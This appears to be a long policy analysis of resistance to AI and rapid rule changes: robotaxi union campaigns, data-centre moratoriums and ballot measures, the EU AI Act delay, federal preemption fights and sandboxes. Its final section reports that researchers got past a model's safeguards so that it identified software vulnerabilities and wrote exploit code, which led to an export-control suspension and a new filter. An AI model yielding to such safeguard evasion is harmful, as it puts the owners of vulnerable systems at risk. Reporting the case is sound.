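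Supporters of the Minneapolis robotaxi regulation spoke openly about employment. Council member Robin Wonsley said she wanted to make sure that technological progress did not displace workers, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). Supporters also raised safety and traffic, but the regulation is mainly a labour rule, since they say it would save thousands of jobs.

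Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, which his office called "a back door ban" that would invite the state to override the city. On 15 October the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* and MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters plan to try again. The city still had no robotaxis after the vote, and Waymo was still testing there with people behind the wheel.

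Frey's description is fair if the monitor's wage removes most of the reason for automating. A monitor paid $16 an hour would add $8 to the cost of each ride if the car made two rides an hour. A monitor might have stopped Waymo's cars from entering a construction zone in California, but could also stop paying attention, as the safety driver did in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona.

### Where opponents need only delay

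The unions succeeded where robotaxi companies needed a new law. In New York and Massachusetts, legislators could protect drivers by doing nothing. Minnesota has no law on autonomous cars, so opponents had to pass a restriction, and a mayor with five allies on the council could block it. It is also unclear whether Minnesota cities have the power to regulate robotaxis.

Union campaigns against robotaxis have achieved little in Texas, Georgia, Arizona and Florida. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* describes how Republican states have welcomed Waymo while Democratic cities such as Boston have resisted it. Unions have more influence over Democratic politicians, but the legal default matters too. Once a state has authorised robotaxis and barred its cities from adding rules, drivers have to persuade the state to reverse its decision, and by then the service has customers who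 would miss it. Waymo still needs legislation in Illinois, where a pilot bill had stalled by November as drivers warned of job losses (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

Washington, DC, is considering a bill that would allow robotaxis but cap each company at 200 vehicles, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). In exchange, the bill, which was revised in November, would give ride-hailing drivers and the contractors who maintain the robotaxis the right to bargain collectively. The cap may protect drivers more than the bargaining right, which would be worth less to them if robotaxis later replaced most of them.

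### Jobs against prices and crashes

The main harm from keeping robotaxis off the roads may be the injuries they would have prevented. Robotaxis in New York would mostly replace professional drivers, who crash less often than the average driver. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, then retracted the finding after Waymo pointed out errors. In the corrected version, Waymo's cars had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026).

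Those figures necessarily compare Waymo's driving in other cities with New York's crash records, and New York may be harder to drive in. If Waymo's safety advantage held there and robotaxis took a tenth of for-hire mileage, injury crashes involving for-hire vehicles would fall by about 6 percent. The gain would be modest at first but large if robotaxis took over most of the market.

The losses would fall on a much smaller group. The head of the Greater Boston Labor Council estimated that driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app drivers in Massachusetts, plus tens of thousands of Teamsters, according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). That is an upper bound because it assumes almost nobody keeps driving. But drivers with no other income could lose far more than any one passenger would gain from a cheaper ride.

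Compensation seems better than either a ban or $111 a head. The Vital City essay suggests making robotaxi companies buy or lease taxi medallions, the city's capped permits for yellow cabs, from their holders. Most app drivers have no medallion, so it also suggests a surcharge on each ride. A $1 surcharge on 500,000 rides a week, roughly Waymo's national total, would raise $26 million a year. Split among all of New York's licensed drivers, that would be only $144 each, but the fund would grow as ridership grew, and the city could pay it only to drivers who lost work.

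The case for a monitor in every car is much weaker. Passengers would pay for the monitor's time even if monitors prevented few crashes, and many displaced drivers would compete for jobs at the minimum wage.

### Workers who can't block automation

Most American workers have none of these protections. In 2024 unions represented about one worker in ten, and 5.9 percent of private-sector employees were members. A company that wants AI to process invoices or answer customers' emails doesn't need a permit, and it usually has no union contract to renegotiate. Few office support workers hold a licence. Their employers can leave posts unfilled when people quit, which gives workers no obvious occasion to strike.

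Office staff could organise, but if AI could do their jobs during a strike, striking would give them less power than it gives dockworkers. Freelance translators and illustrators are in a weaker position still because, as independent contractors, they generally have no right to bargain collectively under federal labour law, and agreeing on prices with each other could break antitrust law. Ride-hailing drivers in Massachusetts had the same problem until voters gave them a way to unionise in 2024. But unlike translation, ride-hailing is an industry where the state decides who may operate.

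German office workers elect works councils, which must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. This covers a good deal of workplace software. A council can use that power to negotiate over training and job security, though it can't normally forbid an employer to automate.

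## Public opposition and the fight over data centres

Office workers usually can't stop an employer from using AI, but they can vote on whether their town allows data centres, the warehouses full of computers where AI companies train and run their models. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. A shortage of them would limit every use of AI, whereas a licensing law keeps AI out of only one profession. No single town can cause a shortage, because it controls only its own land and the developer can try the next town.

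### From a zoning hearing to a state law

A developer that wants to build a data centre on land not zoned for one has to ask the local council to rezone it, and the council has wide discretion to refuse. Most fights therefore start with complaints about a single project at a public hearing. If the council approves the project, residents can sometimes force a referendum. Residents who block a project often ask for a moratorium next, so that they don't have to fight every new proposal separately.

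Most local moratoriums are pauses that give officials time to write development standards, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). The companies find the moratoriums hard to counter because they would have to lobby hundreds of local governments instead of a few legislatures.

A pause on new data centres usually exempts projects that are already well advanced. Charlotte, North Carolina, stopped new proposals for 150 days in June but exempted developments with valid building permits and completed applications, according to The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026). Even an outright refusal may not stop a project. In Saline, Michigan, a developer sued after a local vote against its $16 billion data centre, and the township settled. Construction began weeks after the vote, according to Fortune (2026).

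Counts of these local rules differ widely because they measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports more than 300 moratoriums in October 2026. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* cites a count of more than 500 places in August, but that includes limits on noise, water use and distance from homes, which developers can often meet by changing their designs. The newsletter Interconnected tracks only moratoriums still active, and its total rose from 55 in April to 183 by August.

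On 14 July Governor Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium, an order that freezes state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Maine's legislature had earlier voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

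A few weeks after New York acted, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and grid operator to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before it can go ahead. The order has no end date and no statute behind it, and the state's agriculture commissioner called it "all hat and no cattle". Even so, Diode Ventures cancelled an East Texas project because of Abbott's tougher stance on rural sites, according to Huff (2026), in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash*. Martin (2026), in *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers*, reports that Texas developers now have to seek a community's permission, which they had rarely needed before.

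### The ballot measures of 2026

Voters in 13 US states faced at least 50 local measures on data centres during 2026, including 41 scheduled for the general election on 3 November. By the next day they had decided 47, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, counting votes against proposals that would have encouraged development. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) takes these figures from Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections. The only win for data centres was in North Dakota, according to *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026).

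Some of the measures banned data centres outright, some required a public vote before construction, and others only advised local officials. They reached the ballot mainly in places where opponents had already organised. Twenty-one were in Ohio municipalities, where a campaign group helped many communities draft the wording. The opponents' 46 wins in 47 votes therefore show that they almost always win where they are organised, but not that nearly every American town would vote the same way.

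City councils have been more divided than voters. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 council vote in October, and the council then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. After the election, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, unanimously extended its pause until June 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" although nobody had applied to build one there.

Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several places that, like Boise, acted before any developer arrived, including Independence County, Arkansas, whose moratorium runs through 2031. These rules block no current projects, so they raise the number of bans without reducing planned construction. They could matter later if developers run out of other places that will accept data centres.

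### What residents object to

Residents mostly complain about water, electricity bills, noise, air pollution and the loss of farmland. Complaints about air pollution are strongest where a developer burns gas on site. In Memphis, people who already faced high cancer risks objected to the gas turbines at a data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the NAACP sued.

Secrecy may cause as much trouble as any of these. Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* examines seven disputes and finds that residents objected most consistently to how developers had behaved. Developers had asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, hidden the eventual user behind a shell company, or settled terms in private before the first hearing. Residents who discover such secrecy have good reason to also doubt the developer's figures on water use.

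Carbon Direct adds that late offers of money or local benefits consistently fail. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because all seven cases come from a list of projects that opponents had blocked or stalled, which would leave out any project where such an offer had won over the town.

### Opposition to AI or to the building next door

In March 2026 Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Seventy-one percent were opposed, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, and 27 percent were in favour. Gallup had never asked the question before, so its poll can't show a trend. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll the same year found 11 percent support for a local AI data centre, so the exact level of support seems to depend on how pollsters ask.

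Polls on AI in general go back further. The Pew Research Center asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. Most of the rise therefore came before the wave of moratoriums. In a Marquette Law School survey, 65 percent of voters said the development of AI was bad for society and 35 percent said it was good. These shares add up to 100 percent, so people with mixed feelings apparently had to choose one of the two answers.

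How a state can respond depends on which of these attitudes drives the votes. If people mainly fear higher bills, it can make data centres pay for the power lines they need, as Virginia's regulators have ordered, but that won't satisfy people who object to AI itself.

When Gallup asked opponents of data centres why they objected, half mentioned the strain on local resources, including 18 percent who cited water and 18 percent who cited energy, according to Gizmodo. The election results are harder to interpret. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) treats them as a sign of anger over the AI boom, and in an NBC exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll covered both subjects in one question, so its result doesn't show how much data centres alone mattered. Data Center Watch found little evidence that a position on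 data centres consistently decides elections.

Local effects probably don't explain all of the opposition. In Gallup polls since 2001, opposition to building a nuclear power plant nearby has never exceeded 63 percent, and it would be odd for people to fear a data centre's noise and water use more than a reactor. Brookings suggests that data centres also stand for companies that people distrust, and that worries about jobs and the power of big technology firms add to the opposition. A survey could test this by describing the same building, with the same water and power use, as an AI data centre to some people and as a factory to others. Until then, the most plausible reading is that local effects start most of these fights and distrust of AI makes them harder to settle.

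Opposition comes from both Republican and Democratic areas. Of the 46 blocked or stalled projects on Carbon Direct's list, 28 were in Republican-leaning counties and 16 in Democratic-leaning ones. The higher Republican count doesn't mean Republicans object more, because developers look for cheap rural land, which is mostly in Republican counties.

### Sixteen cancelled projects, or three delayed ones

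*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that local opposition stopped 16 US data centre projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The count comes from Relae, formerly Carbon Direct. The 16 projects were worth $64 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Johnson gives a total of $271 million since 2024, which presumably should be billion.

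The research firm SemiAnalysis reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in October. It checked each project in areas with a moratorium and found that only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned there, in three projects, was likely to be delayed. The other moratoriums either did not apply to the project's site or permit, or did not affect its timeline. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of data centres to come online in 2027.

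| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relae | Projects cancelled, third quarter of 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, second quarter of 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | Capacity in moratorium areas likely to be delayed | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts |
| BloombergNEF | Capacity exposed to the Texas grid audit | 49.8 gigawatts |

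Relae and SemiAnalysis can both be right, because SemiAnalysis looked only at places with a moratorium. In seven of Relae's 16 cancellations, a council refused a single project without declaring a moratorium, and SemiAnalysis would miss those cases.

The projects are also at different stages. Most data centres due to open in 2027 already have their permits, so a new moratorium would come too late to stop them. Cancelled projects had often only reached the stage of an announcement and an application. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) likewise reports greater risk for projects planned for 2028 and later. Supply in 2027 could therefore be almost unaffected even if opponents block much of what would have opened in 2029.

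A project's announced value is a poor guide to its computing power, since it may include the chips or only the building. A better rough estimate comes from CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*, which reports that opposition ended 25 projects in 2025, totalling at least 4.7 gigawatts, or about 0.19 gigawatts each. Sixteen projects of that size would total about 3 gigawatts, which is a lot for one quarter but only about 1 percent of the capacity developers have proposed in the United States, if BloombergNEF's figures are right.

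Neither count measures how much capacity is permanently lost. A developer that loses in one county may build the same data centre in the next, and Relae would still record a cancellation. Nor can either firm count the data centres that developers never apply to build because they expect to lose. Morgan Stanley now tells investors to assess political backlash as a cost, alongside land and power, according to Fortune (2026).

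### Who benefits from each count

Relae advises developers on how to handle communities, so it benefits if they see opposition as a serious danger. Its figures are also somewhat inconsistent and incomplete. Carbon Direct's earlier report lists 46 projects blocked, withdrawn or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026, but its yearly figures for cancellations add up to more than 50. The report had values for only 35 of the 46 projects.

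SemiAnalysis sells a database of more than 5,000 data centres, which it promotes by saying that it checks individual sites while others rely on headlines. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) makes this case for the firm, while accepting that delays and cancellations happen. The firm has an interest in finding that the popular view is wrong, but it also has a reason to be careful, because its customers would notice if capacity in 2027 turned out far below the forecast.

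Data Center Watch, which sells reports on political risk, counted at least 75 blocked and delayed projects in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026*) and 45 in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). In an earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, it warned that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies, because a project may also lack power or money. The $64 billion in that title covers 2024 and early 2025, and Relae's figure for its latest quarter is the same only by coincidence.

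SemiAnalysis has the better method for assessing capacity due by the end of 2027, because it checks whether a rule applies to a particular site when it would matter. Local bans are therefore probably not the main constraint on computing power yet. The Next Web points instead to shortages of transformers, chips and labour, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 will arrive on time.

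Texas could change this, because SemiAnalysis left out a pause by the state's environmental regulator, and a few large sites in Texas matter more than hundreds of small-town bans. Data Center World reports a BloombergNEF estimate that the audit of grid connections puts 49.8 gigawatts at risk, about a fifth of the US pipeline. Much of that might never have been built anyway, but if the audit delayed even a tenth of it, the delayed capacity would be about twice the total SemiAnalysis found in the areas it studied.

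### Burned robotaxis and a lawsuit to stop frontier AI

Some opponents of AI have attacked the machines. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty Waymo car. In June 2025 people at protests in Los Angeles, which were about immigration raids rather than AI, set fire to several more, and Waymo temporarily suspended service in the area. The company has expanded a great deal since. Vandalism makes robotaxis more expensive to run, but union campaigns have kept them out of whole states by influencing who gets a permit.

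Other opponents want to stop AI development, wherever the data centres are. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause large AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The bill uses data centres as leverage over AI policy, whereas most local campaigns only want to get rid of a particular data centre. Brookings reported in July that the bill had gained little support, partly because many members of both parties fear falling behind China.

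On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

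California's unfair competition law favours the plaintiffs in some ways. It is broad, and it lets a court order a company to stop a practice without proof that anyone intended harm. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to spend resources responding to the practice.

The remedy will be harder to get. California courts can decline to act under this law when a case would make them set complex economic policy, and deciding how capable AI models are allowed to be looks like a strong example. The executives' warnings are evidence that the danger is serious, but most of the warnings were about future systems, and a judge would need to connect them to the companies' current conduct. If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind five leading developers at once, which no county can do,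 but it would not bind their competitors, including those in China.

### Why the backlash against nuclear power lasted

Local opposition can outlast a boom, as it did with nuclear power. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was essentially complete in 1984 and eventually cost about $6 billion. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal rules required a workable evacuation plan for each plant. Suffolk County decided that a safe evacuation of Long Island was impossible and refused to take part in planning. The owner agreed in 1989 to sell the plant to the state for $1, and Shoreham never supplied electricity commercially.

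Delay was effective because the owner had already spent the money. A company that has borrowed $5 billion at 8 percent interest pays about $400 million for a year's delay. A developer that holds only an option on farmland loses little from a delay and can go elsewhere. Most data centre disputes happen at that early stage, so opponents can more easily drive a project away than ruin its developer.

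Opposition was only part of nuclear power's problem. US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead, so few powerful interests lost much when a state blocked a reactor. AI companies, by contrast, have no substitute for computing power and are competing to get more of it.

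Some restrictions on nuclear power lasted because they had no expiry date. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. It never approved one, and the law was still in force in 2025. Wisconsin lifted its restrictions in 2016 and Kentucky did so in 2017, once they wanted the electricity. Gallup's *Energy* reports that public support for nuclear power has increased. Gallup's series starts 22 years after Three Mile Island, so it may have missed the peak of opposition to reactors. The polls may therefore overstate how much less popular data centres are than reactors once were.

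Most data centre moratoriums look less durable than California's nuclear law because they expire after some months unless the council votes again to keep them, as Edmond's did. A state would come closer to the nuclear precedent if it barred new data centres until, say, the grid could supply them without raising anyone's bills. The companies might be unable to meet that condition by themselves, and opponents would no longer have to win a vote every year to keep the ban.

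## How quickly the rules change under crisis and competition

California's ban on new nuclear plants has lasted partly because only another statute could end it. Governments also have much faster ways to change rules, but most of those changes can be reversed just as quickly. For example, an agency can immediately stop enforcing a rule, and its next head can start enforcing it again.

The table ranks six instruments by how long they usually take in the United States.

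| Instrument | Who can use it | Usual time | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision not to enforce | The agency or prosecutor in charge of the rule | Hours to weeks | A change of mind in the same office |
| Emergency waiver | An official whom a statute allows to suspend a rule | Days to weeks | The end of the emergency |
| Executive order | The president or a governor | Days to sign, months to carry out | The next president or governor, in a day |
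| Agency rule | An agency acting under a statute | A year or more | Another rulemaking, a court or Congress |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the president or governor | Years, and often never | Another statute, or a court if it is unconstitutional |
| Court ruling | A judge, once somebody sues | Days for a temporary order, years for a final one | An appeal, or sometimes a new statute |

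The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so companies could ignore it without waiting for a formal repeal.

An executive order is nearly as quick, but it mainly tells the government's own agencies what to do and can't repeal a statute. Whether it lasts also depends on who is president. Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months before Donald Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

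The ranking holds in ordinary times. Statutes are slow mostly because legislators disagree, but in March 2020 they briefly agreed. In two days, Congress introduced and passed a law that let the health secretary waive Medicare's limits on telehealth, and the president signed it the next day.

### Telehealth in the first weeks of Covid-19

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, generally used to pay for a video visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic to take the call. The health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, and on 17 March Medicare announced that it would pay for calls from patients' homes anywhere in the country. Other agencies suspended their own rules at about the same time.

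| Rule suspended | Days after the declaration | What became of the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients must be rural and at a clinic | 46 | Permanent for mental health, extended to the end of 2027 for most other care |
| Video apps must meet federal privacy rules | 46 | Lapsed in August 2023 |
| A patient needs an examination in person before a controlled drug | 45 | Extended a year or so at a time, most recently to the end of 2026 |
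| The doctor needs a licence in the patient's state | Varied by state | Mostly lapsed |
| Psychiatric treatment software needs FDA clearance | 74 | Lapsed in 2023 |

Telehealth's share of Medicare primary care visits rose from about 0.1 percent in February 2020 to 43.5 percent in April, according to the health department's analysts. The waivers don't account for the whole increase, because patients were afraid of waiting rooms and many clinics had stopped routine appointments. When in-person visits fall sharply, the telehealth share rises even if the number of telehealth visits stays the same.

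Later figures help separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of fear of infection. Among Medicare patients who used any service that telehealth could provide, the share who used telehealth at least once in a quarter fell from about 47 percent in spring 2020 to about 13 percent by the end of 2023, although Medicare was still paying for calls from home. The payment rule had been limiting telehealth use in March 2020. Once the rule was gone and the danger had passed, the preferences of patients and doctors became the limit, and use stayed far above its level before the pandemic.

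Congress never made the main waiver permanent, but it kept extending it. The payments lapsed on 1 October 2025 because of a government shutdown, and Congress restored and backdated them 43 days later. If the current extension runs its full term, the emergency measure will have lasted almost eight years. By each deadline, patients and clinics relied on the payments. Few people defended the privacy waiver in the same way, since a clinic could buy a compliant video app.

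Most of these waivers changed where a doctor could work and left the doctor in charge. A few went further. In August 2020 the health secretary widened pharmacists' scope of practice by letting them give childhood vaccines throughout the country, overriding states that reserved this work for other professions. The last row of the table is the closest to AI. In April 2020 the FDA stopped requiring its usual clearance for low-risk software that treats psychiatric disorders, and the company Akili used the policy to release a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The evidence that a crisis can suspend rules is therefore strong for rules on where care happens, but thin for rules on who or what provides it.

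### The EU postpones its rules for high-risk AI

Competition between countries has changed the rules more slowly than the pandemic did. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 with its main duties scheduled to take effect later.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these stand alone, such as software that screens job applicants, marks students or decides who gets essential services. Others are safety parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The developer must assess and reduce risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It must also put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. An employer or hospital that uses the system must follow the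 developer's instructions and assign competent people to supervise it.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first deadline. Companies that had spent money to be ready for August did worse than those that had risked waiting for a postponement, which weakens the incentive to prepare for the next deadline.

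One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance weren't ready. The Commission wanted to begin the countdown to the compliance deadline only once it had confirmed that standards were available. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to decide in 2027 whether to delay the rules again.

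The other reason was competitiveness. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, calls the law a decisive step "towards a more competitive European Union" in a Council press release, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, one conservative group had said it would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules. The abstentions therefore don't show support for the old dates. The Greens and The Left argued that the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

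For some products, the effect of the delay lasts much longer than the delay itself. A developer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that stays the same for ten years could therefore escape the duties for all ten, though a developer that replaces its model every few months will probably not escape them for long. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

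The delay also leaves other laws in place. An AI diagnostic tool, for example, still needs approval under the EU's medical device rules, whatever happens to the AI Act.

After a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, the Council and Parliament used the same law to ban AI systems that undress real people in pictures without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. The ban, which the Commission hadn't proposed, entered the negotiations in March 2026 and applied from 2 December, so legislators agreed on a new prohibition as quickly as on a postponement.

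### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Since 2025, the Trump administration has tried to free AI companies from state laws, and has had much more trouble than the European Commission did. Congress can preempt a state law by passing a statute, but a president can't do it alone.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of those laws by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

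The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that neither the president nor the FTC can override state laws. EPIC is right about the president's order and largely right about the FTC's statement, which sets out the agency's opinion of the law. A judge would have to agree with that opinion before a state law could be struck down. By 29 November no court had ruled on the theory and Congress had passed no legislation on the matter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

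Colorado still retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which would have made companies guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The federal campaign may have helped, but Colorado might well have rewritten the law without the lawsuit, because Polis had doubted it since he signed it and local businesses had lobbied against it from the start.

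Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have shrunk each time they have come back. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, and the Senate removed it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second Republican attempt that November, which also failed. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, including by banning AI therapy or allowing only doctors to prescribe.

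In November Trahan proposed a further retreat: a federal law that would set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Her party takes over the House in January 2027, so such a bill has better prospects than a broad ban on state laws. It would give AI companies little relief from the states they complain about most.

### Whether the race with China changed votes

Supporters of preemption have consistently argued that fifty sets of state rules would help China win the AI race. The votes suggest that this argument persuades fewer legislators than one might expect from how often it is made.

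The House approved the ten-year ban by 215 votes to 214, but as a small part of a huge budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had. The Senate then voted on the ban separately and removed it 99–1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it. Still, Cruz could not win a majority for the ban in a Senate his own party controlled.

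Fear of China may be more effective at preventing new restrictions than at removing existing ones. It is one reason the bill for a national pause on data centres had so few supporters. Legislators who already prefer not to act can cite China without political risk, but those who vote to cancel a state's law have to explain themselves to its governor and to voters who wanted protection.

The administration has not followed the argument consistently either. In June 2026 it restricted the most advanced American models. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that this policy could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Most of this evidence comes from votes on bills that contained many other things, and legislators rarely say which argument decided their vote, so China may have mattered more in private than the results show.

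### Sandboxes as a standing way to relax rules

A regulatory sandbox avoids most of these fights because the legislature votes once to authorize it and officials then apply it case by case. Britain's financial regulator opened one of the first in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that start-ups raised about 15 percent more capital in the two years after entering it. This is good evidence that investors value a regulator's attention, but it does not show whether customers were better off.

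US states including Texas and Delaware have since created sandbox frameworks for AI, and Utah used its own for its prescribing pilots. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that sandboxes let officials find gaps in the rules while the technology is still changing. This is an advantage over a statute, which legislators have to write before anyone has seen how the product performs. The disadvantage for a company is that its permission lasts only a short time and doesn't extend to other companies.

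The SANDBOX Act, a federal bill Cruz introduced in September 2025, would offer much longer waivers. AI developers could apply for relief from federal regulations for up to ten years in total, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026). A company that also had a state waiver like Utah's could in principle clear the state and federal barriers at once.

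Ten years is a long time for an experiment, though, because a developer might sell a dozen generations of its system before the waiver ran out, and hospitals would by then depend on it. Judging by the telehealth payments, the original rule would then be hard to bring back. A shorter term that the agency could renew only after publishing results would keep more of the benefit of testing.

The EU's AI sandboxes mainly give companies supervision and some protection from fines, rather than suspending the law. Each member state was supposed to have one by August 2026, but the law that delayed the high-risk duties also gave governments another year to set them up.

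### Two models disappear for 19 days

The rules can also tighten suddenly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). From then on it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own employees in the United States.

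The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, the order did not stop a determined attacker from doing either. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

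The company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the department let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once and requires no public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

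Lawyers doubt that the export laws reach this far. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the export rules are a strained fit.

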